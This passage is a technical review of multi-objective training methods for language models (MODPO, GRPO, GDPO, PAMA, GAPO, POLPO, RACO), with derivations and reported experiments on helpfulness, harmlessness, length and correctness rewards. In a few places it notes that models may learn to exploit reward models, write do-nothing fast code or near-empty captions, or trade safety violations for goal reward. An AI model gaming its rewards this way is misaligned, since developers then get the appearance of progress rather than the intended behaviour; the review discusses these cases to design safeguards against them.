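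Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) ran into this imbalance in *Two is better than one*. They trained small models on mathematics without using correct answers, relying instead on two rewards computed from the model's own outputs. The agreement reward is the share of sampled answers that agree with a given answer, so it lies between 0 and 1. The confidence reward measures how confident the model is in each token, on a scale that depends on its vocabulary size. When they added the rewards before rescaling, the confidence reward contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the agreement reward, and accuracy suffered.

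The developer also has to decide which responses to use when measuring the spread. Harmlessness scores may vary very little between answers to the same prompt but a lot between prompts, because some requests are dangerous and most are not. Training can change only the answers, so if the standard deviation is 10 across the whole dataset but 1 among answers to a typical prompt, dividing the scores by 10 leaves harmlessness with a tenth of the influence the developer intended.

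### MODPO

Zhou and colleagues proposed multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) to reach the same target without reinforcement learning. MODPO extends DPO, which trains directly on comparisons.

DPO relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which makes a response's reward equal to $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels. Let $y^+$ be the response that annotators preferred, $y^-$ the one they rejected, and

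$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The difference in reward is then $\beta\Delta$, and DPO minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ over the comparisons. The language model takes the place of the reward model, so training it to predict people's choices also trains it to produce the responses they prefer.

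With two objectives, the same formula holds for the weighted sum $w_1r_1 + w_2r_2$. Solving it for the first reward gives

$$r_1(x,y^+) - r_1(x,y^-) = \frac{\beta}{w_1}\Delta - \frac{w_2}{w_1}\big(r_2(x,y^+) - r_2(x,y^-)\big).$$

MODPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry model for the first objective. The loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_1}\Delta - \frac{w_2}{w_1}\big(r_2(x,y^+) - r_2(x,y^-)\big)\right)\right],$$

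where the average runs over the comparisons for the first objective only. An ordinary reward model, which the developer trains once and uses for every weighting, supplies $r_2$. With more than two objectives, the second term becomes a sum over all the others. The weight $w_1$ has to be positive.

For example, suppose 73% of people find $y^+$ more helpful than $y^-$, which corresponds to a helpfulness gap of 1 point, but its harmlessness score is 2 points lower. With equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is smallest when $0.2\Delta + 2 = 1$, so $\Delta = -5$. Training therefore makes $y^+$ about 150 times less likely relative to $y^-$ than it was in the reference policy, although annotators preferred it. This is correct for the weighted sum, where $y^+$ is half a point worse. If the range of the harmlessness scores $r_2$ were ten times as wide, they would outweigh the annotators' judgements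 of helpfulness, as they would in MORLHF.

In their main comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained models on 10,000 BeaverTails examples at six weightings, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. They used two existing reward models both to label the training pairs and to score the results. MODPO's frontier was at least as good as MORLHF's at both penalty strengths they tried. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can easily learn through reinforcement learning to refuse, which is harmless. With the stronger penalty, MODPO had a clearer lead but moved somewhat further from the reference policy. MODPO also beat two simpler extensions of DPO, one that averages the parameters of two specialist models and one that mixes the two sets of comparisons.

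MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for MORLHF. On a second task, answering questions from a given text, it took 9.4 hours against 34.0 and again produced better trade-offs. However, Zhou and colleagues scored those answers with the same reward models they had used in training. At these rates, six weightings of the first task take 24 GPU hours rather than 83, but the total still grows with the number of weight vectors. They used only automatic evaluators on both tasks. Their proof that MODPO and MORLHF have the same optimum assumes perfect training, and MODPO learns only from stored responses.

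### What GRPO loses when rewards are added first

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, the model samples a group of $G$ responses. GRPO compares each response's reward $R_j$ with the rest of its group and computes an advantage,

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

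Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Older algorithms need a second network to predict the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

Developers with several rewards usually add them and apply the formula to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, argues that this loses information. If there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and two responses earn totals of 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, because each total's difference from the mean doubles and so does the standard deviation. A response that succeeds on both objectives is therefore reinforced no more strongly than one that succeeds on only one.

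Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\frac{r_{i,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,G})}.$$

Totals of 0 and 1 still give ∓0.7071, since the responses differ on only one reward. Totals of 0 and 2 give ∓1.4142. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

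In *BalCapRL*, a paper on image captioning, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to rewards that can take any value. They prove that under GRPO, if the other responses stay the same, a response's advantage depends only on its total reward. Two captions with equal totals therefore get equal advantages, even if one is accurate but clumsy and the other is fluent but vague.

This is a drawback only if the developer wants to treat the two captions differently. With equal weights, a point of fluency counts as much as a point of accuracy, so equal totals should get equal advantages. The first example is a better argument against GRPO, but it concerns how strongly each prompt affects the model. If a model could learn every prompt independently, that strength would change the speed of learning but not the best policy. In a real network, all prompts share the same parameters, so it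 can also affect the outcome.

Another of Liu and colleagues' examples fails at equal weights. Three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives every response zero advantage. GDPO does too, because the normalised rewards, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), cancel when added, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages.

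### Normalising separately changes the target

GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, which changes the weights. Within a group, the effective weight of reward $i$ is $w_i/\mathrm{std}_i$, which differs from prompt to prompt. This keeps a reward with ten times the spread of the others from dominating them, but it also means that GDPO no longer maximises a fixed weighted sum.

The change can do harm. Fully answering the mild question, rather than refusing, raises helpfulness by 0.8 points and lowers harmlessness by 0.2. Fully answering the dangerous one raises helpfulness by 0.5 and lowers harmlessness by 1. Under equal weights, the weighted sum is higher when the model answers the mild question and refuses the dangerous one.

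Suppose every sampled response is either a full answer or a refusal. After separate normalisation, the full answers' advantage on helpfulness equals their disadvantage on harmlessness, whatever the original gaps were. With equal weights, the two cancel on both questions and the model learns nothing. If it began by answering each question half the time, its average helpfulness stays 0.325 higher, and its average harmlessness 0.3 lower, than if it always refused. Answering only the mild question would be better on both rewards, with helpfulness 0.4 higher and harmlessness 0.1 lower than always refusing. With slightly more weight on helpfulness, GDPO would teach the model to answer both questions, however dangerous the second one was. The problem does not arise when both rewards are either 0 or 1, because normalisation then has no differences in size to remove.

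### GDPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call software tools. One reward, between −3 and 3, scored the call's correctness, and the other was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 if not. They trained each model five times with GDPO and five times with GRPO, then tested it on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its outputs had the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The differences were smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, which averaged 40.9% accuracy with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and had the right format 82.2% of the time with GDPO and 81.6% with GRPO.

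GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation does give different advantages for totals of 0 and 1 than for totals of 0 and 2, but the smaller model trained this way never learned the format and scored 0%. Making the advantages more distinct is therefore not enough by itself.

For mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 40,000 competition problems and tested each on five benchmarks. GDPO kept more responses within the limit than GRPO in all fifteen comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is too strong for accuracy. The largest accuracy gain over GRPO was for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on AIME, a hard American school competition, where GDPO scored 29.4% and GRPO 23.1%. GRPO's correctness reward started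 to fall after about 400 of the 500 training steps. Before training, the model scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its responses were too long, compared with 6.5% after GDPO. GDPO therefore scored higher than GRPO mostly because it lost less accuracy while shortening the answers.

On programming problems with DeepSeek-R1-7B, using rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO raised the share of tests passed on all four benchmarks by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points, with responses of about the same length. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' programs passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and fewer of its responses were too long.

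### Later tests

Several groups have since found separate normalisation useful in other settings. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models that write several tokens at once, with one reward for correct answers and one for speed. Normalising the rewards separately produced fewer ties between responses and steadier training. In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that training on either faithfulness to the prompt or human preference alone made the other worse, while GDPO improved both. Joarder and colleagues used GDPO for their agreement and confidence rewards, but they needed another safeguard against overconfidence to stop their model degenerating after about 240 steps.

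However, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published handbook based on training runs on one or a few GPUs, lists GDPO among the ideas that failed. This is limited evidence because it comes from one practitioner's experience.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *CorrGRPO*, training four programming models on seven rewards, including valid syntax, passing all tests and speed. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on four benchmarks.

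| Parameters | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO and GRPO perform about equally well except with the largest model. CorrGRPO adds the rewards first, as GRPO does, but divides by a number that depends on how strongly the rewards are correlated, not on how widely they vary. Within a group, this multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by the same positive factor, so responses with equal totals still tie. CorrGRPO nevertheless outperforms GDPO, which suggests that the relative size of updates from different prompts matters at least as much as these ties when learning from several rewards. However, the researchers may have tuned CorrGRPO, their own method, more carefully than the alternatives.

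A different criticism concerns safety. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on agents that care for patients, points out that GDPO treats a safety violation as one normalised reward among several. A response that violates a safety rule but earns 8 points for reaching its goal can therefore get a higher advantage than a safe one that earns 5. Any weighted sum, normalised or not, allows a high score on one reward to offset a low score on another. A developer who wants to prevent this needs to set a floor on the safety reward or make the other rewards conditional on safety.

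### Why weights may not set priorities

In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, both methods reached almost the full length reward within the first 100 steps, while correctness fell and recovered only later. Writing less is easier to learn than solving harder problems. Lowering the weight on length to protect accuracy can have little effect under GRPO.

Suppose a model gives four wrong answers to a problem, two of them within the length limit. Only the length reward varies, and its weight cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of GRPO's advantage formula. The short answers get an advantage of 0.87 and the long ones −0.87, whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this effect in agents with an extra reward for predicting what will happen next. Their training collapsed at every weight tested over a tenfold range. GDPO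 multiplies the advantage by the weight after normalising, so the weight still has an effect in this example, unless correctness is tied in every group in the batch, in which case the final rescaling cancels it.

Liu and colleagues tested different weights on DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME responses over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. It clearly rose only at 0.25. They conclude that weights don't reliably set priorities when one objective is much easier than another.

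The numbers have another possible explanation, which involves no failure of training. Let $p_s$ be the chance that a short response is correct and $p_l$ the chance that a long one is. With a weight of $w$ on length, a short response earns $p_s + w$ on average and a long one earns $p_l$. Going over the limit pays only if

$$p_l - p_s > w.$$

At a weight of 1, a longer answer never earns more total reward, and at 0.5 it does so only if the extra length raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems are likely to benefit that much, so a perfectly trained model would give short answers to nearly all problems at any weight from 0.5 to 1. Many weightings can share the same best policy, and here the developer chose among weights that all strongly favoured short answers.

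It can also be hard to predict which reward will be easy to learn. *SAW* (2026) reports a tool-calling run with equal weights in which the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing, although format seems simpler to learn.

### Paying the easy reward only after the hard one

Liu and colleagues make the easy reward conditional on the hard one, a remedy they take from earlier work on reasoning models. The model receives $r_{\text{easy}}$ only if $r_{\text{hard}}$ reaches a threshold $t$, and otherwise receives 0 in its place. In the mathematics task, a response earns the length reward only if it is short and correct.

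A short response now earns $p_s(1+w)$ on average, so a long one is better if $p_l > (1+w)p_s$. On a hard problem with $p_s = 0.1$ and $p_l = 0.4$, the original rewards at a weight of 1 give 1.1 for a short response and 0.4 for a long one. The conditional version gives 0.2 and 0.4, so the long response is better. On an easy problem with $p_s = 0.9$ and $p_l = 0.95$, the short response earns more under both versions. The condition therefore changes which policy is best, as well as the order in which the model learns.

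With GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-7B gave the following results. Each entry is the percentage of correct answers, followed by the percentage of responses over the limit.

| Benchmark | Before training | Ordinary length reward | Conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4 / 85.6 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| AMC | 82.9 / 57.2 | 84.0 / 0.3 | 85.9 / 3.8 |
| Olympiad | 58.2 / 60.6 | 59.7 / 0.4 | 60.8 / 6.2 |
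| MATH | 93.6 / 26.0 | 93.9 / 0.1 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
| Minerva | 49.8 / 41.8 | 53.8 / 0.1 | 53.4 / 1.0 |

The gain is largest on AIME, where accuracy rose above its level before training, but about one response in eight exceeded the length limit. GRPO with the same conditional reward reached only 53.3% on AIME, with 29.2% of responses too long. The weights also became more useful, because lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long responses for both methods.

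Under this condition, a wrong answer gets no reward for being short, so training doesn't push the model to be brief on problems it can't solve. A policy that gave up quickly on those problems would be just as accurate with shorter answers, so it would dominate the trained policy on the two original rewards.

Making a reward conditional also helps when it would otherwise be easy to exploit. Hu and colleagues reward fast code only if it passes every test, since a program that does nothing runs very fast. Ye and colleagues reward fluent captions only if their length is within a set range of a reference caption's, because a one-sided limit would let the model raise its accuracy by saying almost nothing.

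### What developers report

Some released models have used a condition to choose between rewards, and others have simply added them. Meta's report on Llama 2 (2023) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each giving scores between 0 and 1. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. For an unmarked prompt, a safety score of 0.2 was therefore no worse than 0.9, but at 0.14 the answer's helpfulness no longer counted. Meta then standardised the reward, partly to keep it in proportion to the KL penalty.

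DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language directly to the reward for accuracy. The developers did this because the model tended to mix languages in its reasoning. They accepted slightly worse performance in return for more readable reasoning.

According to Liu and colleagues, the later DeepSeek-V3.2 combines rewards for correct outcomes with length penalties and a reward for consistent language. It also uses the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so when only one reward varies within a group, its weight still determines the size of the update.

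## Training without a fixed weighting

Some training methods compute new reward weights at every step from the model's progress so far. Others use no weights and learn only from pairs in which one response is better in at least one respect and worse in none.

### A direction that improves every objective

Let $J_i(\theta)$ be the expected reward on objective $i$ for a model with parameters $\theta$. Its gradient $\nabla J_i$ has one entry for each parameter and points in the direction that increases $J_i$ fastest. A small step along a vector $d$ changes $J_i$ by roughly the step size times the dot product $d \cdot \nabla J_i$, so $J_i$ increases if that product is positive.

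Suppose a model has two parameters, and its two objectives have gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$. Their dot product is −0.5, so following either gradient alone makes the other objective worse. Training on a weighted sum follows $\alpha g_1 + (1-\alpha) g_2$, which improves both objectives only if $\alpha$ is between 0.33 and 0.71. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the direction is (−0.2, 0.8), and moving along it improves the second objective at a rate of 0.9 but worsens the first at a rate of 0.2.

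The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, chooses the weights that make the averaged gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i \nabla J_i(\theta)\Big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i = 1.$$

In the example, the squared length is $(1.5\alpha - 0.5)^2 + (1-\alpha)^2$, which is smallest at $\alpha = 7/13$, or about 0.54. The direction is then (4/13, 6/13), and its dot product with each gradient is 4/13, so both objectives gain about 0.31.

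The gains are equal because the average is as short as possible. If a step along it improved the first objective more than the second, moving a little weight to the second gradient would shorten it. With more objectives, all those with positive weight improve equally, and those with zero weight improve at least as much. The algorithm recomputes the gradients and weights after each step.

### Pareto stationarity

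The algorithm stops when the shortest average is zero. A parameter setting is Pareto stationary if some weights $\alpha_i$, non-negative and summing to one, give

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i \nabla J_i(\theta) = 0.$$

A parameter setting is Pareto stationary if no direction has a positive dot product with every objective's gradient. When the parameters can be adjusted freely, every Pareto optimal setting is Pareto stationary, because a small step in a direction that improved every objective would produce a policy that dominates the current one. But a Pareto stationary setting may not be Pareto optimal.

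In the five-action example, action 2 earns (0.8, 0.2) and action 4 earns (0.8, 0.7). Suppose a model can choose only between these two. Reward 1 is always 0.8, so its gradient is zero. Putting all the weight on reward 1 makes the weighted average of the gradients zero, so the algorithm stops immediately. This happens even if the model nearly always takes action 2, which action 4 dominates.

Stationarity also describes only the effect of small changes. If both objectives were the same reward, every local peak of that reward would be Pareto stationary, however low it was. A proof that a method converges to a Pareto stationary point therefore guarantees no more than the usual convergence proofs for a single reward.

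### PAMA

Multiple-gradient descent needs a gradient for each objective, and for a language model each gradient has billions of entries. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) estimate that ten objectives and ten billion parameters would require about $10^{12}$ operations. This is about as many as a model of that size needs to process 50 tokens, though they call it infeasible. Memory is a more serious obstacle, because ten such gradients take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Computing them also requires ten backward passes instead of one.

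PAMA works with advantages instead of gradients. It builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and computes an advantage for each objective, which measures how much better a response did than expected. It sets negative advantages to zero, then takes the weighted average closest to zero, which is always the smallest of the resulting values. A response with advantages of 2 and 0.5 therefore gets 0.5, while one with 2 and −0.1 gets 0.

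He and Maghsudi claim that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, but their proof treats the policy as a single probability. The claim can fail when there are several possible responses. Suppose a model chooses with equal probability between three responses, scored on helpfulness and harmlessness: a full explanation A at (1, 0), a guarded answer B at (0.4, 0.4) and a refusal C at (0, 1). Its average is 0.47 on each objective. A is above average only on helpfulness, C only on harmlessness, and B on neither. If PAMA applies its rule to each response separately, every combined advantage is zero and the model stops learning. Yet moving B's probability equally to A and C would raise both averages to 0.5.

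In their first experiment, He and Maghsudi trained the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 to write long and positive film reviews. PAMA scored 2.32 for sentiment and 1.42 for length, compared with 1.62 and 1.23 for MORLHF and 1.47 and 1.19 for an approximate version of multiple-gradient descent. They then trained LLaMA-2-7B for harmlessness and length. PAMA had the best harmlessness score, 0.44 against −0.13 for MORLHF and −0.28 for approximate multiple-gradient descent, but its responses were the shortest, at about 440 characters against 750 and 1,270, so none of these three models dominates another. Each model comes from a single training run.

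Lu and colleagues later reimplemented PAMA, whose code was not public, and used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, rewarding accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The model reached an accuracy of about 0.36, compared with 0.83 when trained using GRPO with fixed weights. PAMA's results hardly changed when they used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Perhaps too few responses were above average on all three rewards for the model to learn much.

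### GAPO

Equal gains are not always desirable. Suppose the first objective is close to its maximum and its gradient has shrunk from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0). Multiple-gradient descent now gains only 0.007 on each objective, although the second gradient is as long as before. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a main weakness of the algorithm, because an objective with little left to gain slows progress on the others.

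The GAPO method divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$ before looking for the shortest average. Progress on each objective is then proportional to the length of its original gradient raised to the power $p$. In the example, both objectives still improve, but the unfinished one improves much faster. The gains are 0.028 and 0.31 with $p=1$, and 0.006 and 0.74 with $p=2$.

Li and colleagues compute gradients only for the network's last layer to save memory, so the resulting direction may harm an objective through the other layers. They trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, then tested it on that dataset and on Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Each table entry gives the helpfulness score, then the harmlessness score.

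| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 2.33 / 1.78 | 5.75 / 5.25 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 / 1.83 | 7.62 / 5.70 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 / 5.94 | 10.90 / 8.22 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 / 7.92 | 12.56 / 9.82 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 / 6.81 | 12.87 / 9.58 |

Both versions of GAPO dominate multiple-gradient descent on both test sets. Safe RLHF barely improved harmlessness, probably because the starting model already nearly met the required level, so the weight on harmlessness quickly fell.

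The same reward models provided both the training signal and these scores, so the language models may have partly learned to exploit them. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge helpfulness on 129 prompts and harmlessness on 83. GAPO with $p=1$ again did well, but GAPO with $p=2$ did much worse, although the reward models had rated the two versions about equally.

### Changing the weights during training

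Lu and colleagues propose two ways to adjust training as it proceeds. One uses hypervolume, the volume of reward space that a set of results dominates. After each step, the algorithm tests the model on validation problems and calculates how much hypervolume the new result adds to the undominated results so far. It then multiplies every reward in the next step by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta\mathrm{HV}),$$

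where $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ is the added hypervolume. The factor is 0.5 if the last step added nothing, and it approaches 2 for a large gain.

Multiplying every reward by the same factor does not change the developer's weights. It mainly speeds up training after a successful step and slows it after an unsuccessful one. With GRPO in its usual form, it should have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. Any gains with GRPO must therefore come from random variation or a difference in the implementation.

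Lu and colleagues tested the hypervolume scheme on Qwen3-8B with the Math500 problems, using three fixed weightings and three algorithms, GRPO and the simpler REINFORCE and RLOO. They averaged the scores of the undominated checkpoints from each run. The scheme was better on all three measures (accuracy, length and clarity) in four of the nine comparisons, and the other five were mixed. With REINFORCE and half the weight on accuracy, for example, accuracy rose from 0.789 to 0.805 and the average length fell from 837 to 827 tokens. One of the four clear wins was with GRPO, where accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850. These differences are small enough that they may well be noise.

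Their other scheme does change the weights. It gives each objective an influence score, the dot product of its gradient with the sum of all the gradients:

$$I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_{k=1}^m \nabla J_k.$$

It then multiplies each weight by $\exp(\eta I_i/\mu)$, where $I_i$ is the objective's influence score, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ limits how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to sum to one. For gradients $g_1 = (1,0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$, the influence scores are 0.5 and 0.75. If $\eta/\mu = 1$, equal weights become 0.44 and 0.56. An objective gains weight if its gradient is long or if improving it also helps the others.

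The scheme has a built-in preference, even though the developer does not have to state any. Lu and colleagues derive the rule by finding the weights that would most improve the unweighted sum of all the objectives after the next step. A one-point gain therefore counts equally on every reward, and rescaling a reward would change the result.

In the experiments, the weight on conciseness fell to about 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept rising, because the model learned to be concise quickly and accuracy was harder to learn. With GRPO, this scheme matched the best fixed weighting's accuracy of 0.836 and cut the average length from 831 tokens to 650. With REINFORCE, its accuracy was 0.802, compared with at most 0.764 for fixed weights. Across the three algorithms, it reached its undominated results about six training steps sooner than fixed weights, which needed around 70.

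However, fixed weights had done much better in the hypervolume experiments, which kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it during training. With GRPO and most of the weight on conciseness and clarity, fixed weights had reached an accuracy of 0.837 at 650 tokens, almost the same as the gradient scheme. With REINFORCE and equal weights, they had reached 0.798 at 872 tokens, whereas the gradient scheme needed 1,202 tokens for 0.802. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from a learning-rate schedule that worked badly with fixed weights. In other tests, including one on writing safe database queries, Lu and colleagues used the same constant learning rate for every method and report that both schemes still beat fixed weights. But on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and both schemes brought little improvement.

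### Learning only from clear improvements

Another approach is to avoid combining the objectives. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, study tasks in which a computer can check each requirement, such as whether a program passes a given test. Their method, POLPO, applies dominance to individual responses. One response dominates another if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more.

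Suppose three programs have the following results on three tests, where 1 is a pass.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Program 1 dominates program 3. Program 2 is not comparable with either, because it alone passes the third test. A reward for passing every test gives all three programs zero, so they give GRPO no training signal. A reward based on the share of tests passed ranks program 1 above program 2, although nobody has decided that the first two tests matter more than the third.

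POLPO uses only the comparison between programs 1 and 3. It gives each program the same score as DPO, $s = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and turns the scores into probabilities for complete rankings. A program takes first place with probability proportional to $e^s$, and the rest compete for second place in the same way. Three of the six possible rankings put program 1 above program 3, and their probabilities add up to

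$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}}.$$

Training raises this probability. The score of program 2 cancels out, so the comparison says nothing about where it belongs.

With a single comparison, POLPO is the same as DPO. With several, it maximises the probability that all of them hold in one ranking. If programs X and Y both dominate Z and all three scores are equal, this probability is 1/3, while multiplying the probabilities of the two separate comparisons would give 1/4. In the coding experiments, with eight responses per prompt, computing the POLPO loss instead of GRPO's added less than 0.1% to the training time.

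Yamashita and colleagues first tested POLPO on FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise. The program must return "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and the number itself otherwise. A small policy fills in three branches, each with a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words, and every input from 1 to 60 is a separate check. Only two of the about 5.5 million possible programs are correct.

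POLPO reached a 0.9 probability of writing a correct program after about 96,000 to 100,000 samples on average. It did so in all five training runs on each of three versions of the task, which used divisors 3 and 5, 3 and 7, or 3 and 11. GRPO rewarded only for complete success never reached that probability in 512,000 samples, because it learns nothing until it happens to sample a correct program. GRPO rewarded for the share of checks passed reached it in three of the five runs on each of the first two versions and in one run on the third.

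In the version with 3 and 11, counting passes can mislead. A program with branches for 3 and 11 but none for 33 passes 59 of the 60 checks. A program with branches for 33 and 3 but none for 11 handles 33 correctly but passes only 56. Counting passes favours the first program, while POLPO ranks neither above the other. After 153,600 samples, GRPO's programs passed 98% of the checks on average but had only a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly.

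The coding experiments used language models. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which the model's program passed every test. MBPP is a set of short Python problems, and APPS contains problems from programming competitions.

| Training | MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3-4B | APPS, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 |
| GRPO, complete success | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 |
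| GRPO, share of tests passed | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 |
| GDPO | 36.5 | 66.6 | 23.4 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 |

For Qwen3-4B, POLPO leads the better GRPO version by about 1.3 points, and its score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points over three training runs. The APPS results come from one run each. On MBPP, applying DPO separately to each dominating pair gave only 39.7% for the smaller model, so the joint ranking seems to matter as well as the choice of comparisons. When Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on another set of problems, AceCode, POLPO and GRPO both scored 78.0% on HumanEval. On a version of HumanEval with extra tests, POLPO scored 72.6% and GRPO scored 70.7%, a difference of three problems out of 164.

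POLPO gets no signal from a group in which no response dominates another, as Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge. It works best when one response can satisfy every check, because the frontier is then a single point and no trade-off is needed. When requirements compete, it can favour some over others even though nobody chose those priorities. On mathematics problems with extra formatting instructions, Qwen3-0.6B without step-by-step reasoning followed every instruction in 81.4% of cases after POLPO and 55.7% after GRPO with a reward for complete success. But it solved 26.9% of the problems after POLPO, compared with 31.4% after GRPO.

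### Which trade-off training reaches

Suppose a model can give only the full explanation A or the refusal C. Any change that raises its helpfulness lowers its harmlessness by the same amount, so the two gradients are exact opposites and every mixture of A and C is Pareto stationary. Multiple-gradient descent and GAPO therefore leave the model unchanged. The gradient scheme of Lu and colleagues does too if it starts with equal weights, because the gradients cancel and neither objective has any influence. PAMA finds no response that is above average on both objectives, and POLPO finds no response that dominates the other. As a result, a model that answered 90% of risky requests before training still does so afterwards.

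Training can usually improve both objectives at first. It moves towards the Pareto frontier and stops either somewhere on it or at a worse stationary point. The developer does not choose the stopping point, which depends on the starting model and, for some methods, on the scales of the rewards.

Li and colleagues also offer P-GAPO, a version of GAPO that takes the user's weights $\lambda_i$. It scales every gradient to length 1 and follows their weighted sum instead of looking for the shortest average. In a comparison with MORLHF, P-GAPO did better when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and MORLHF did slightly better when it was 0.2 or 0.8.

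However, the weights in P-GAPO do not specify a stopping point. The weighted sum of two gradients of length 1 is at least $|\lambda_1 - \lambda_2|$ long, so it can be zero only if the weights are equal. With exact gradients and a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, the model that chooses between A and C would keep moving towards A until it almost never refused. A weight of 0.9 would produce the same result faster. The intermediate trade-offs that Li and colleagues found probably depend on noise in the gradients and on when training stopped.

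RACO, from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), needs no reward models. Each objective has its own set of comparisons and its own DPO loss, and RACO sums these losses using the user's weights $w_i$. At each step, RACO starts from the gradient of this sum, $g_0$, and adds a correction whose length is a fraction $c$ of the length of $g_0$.

The correction comes from conflict-averse gradient descent, a 2021 method for training one network on several tasks. It is chosen to maximize the smallest gain on any objective. The correction is a weighted average of the objectives' gradients, and it may give a large weight to an objective that the user considers unimportant. RACO therefore caps each objective's weight in the correction at the user's weight $w_i$, then rescales the correction to its original length.

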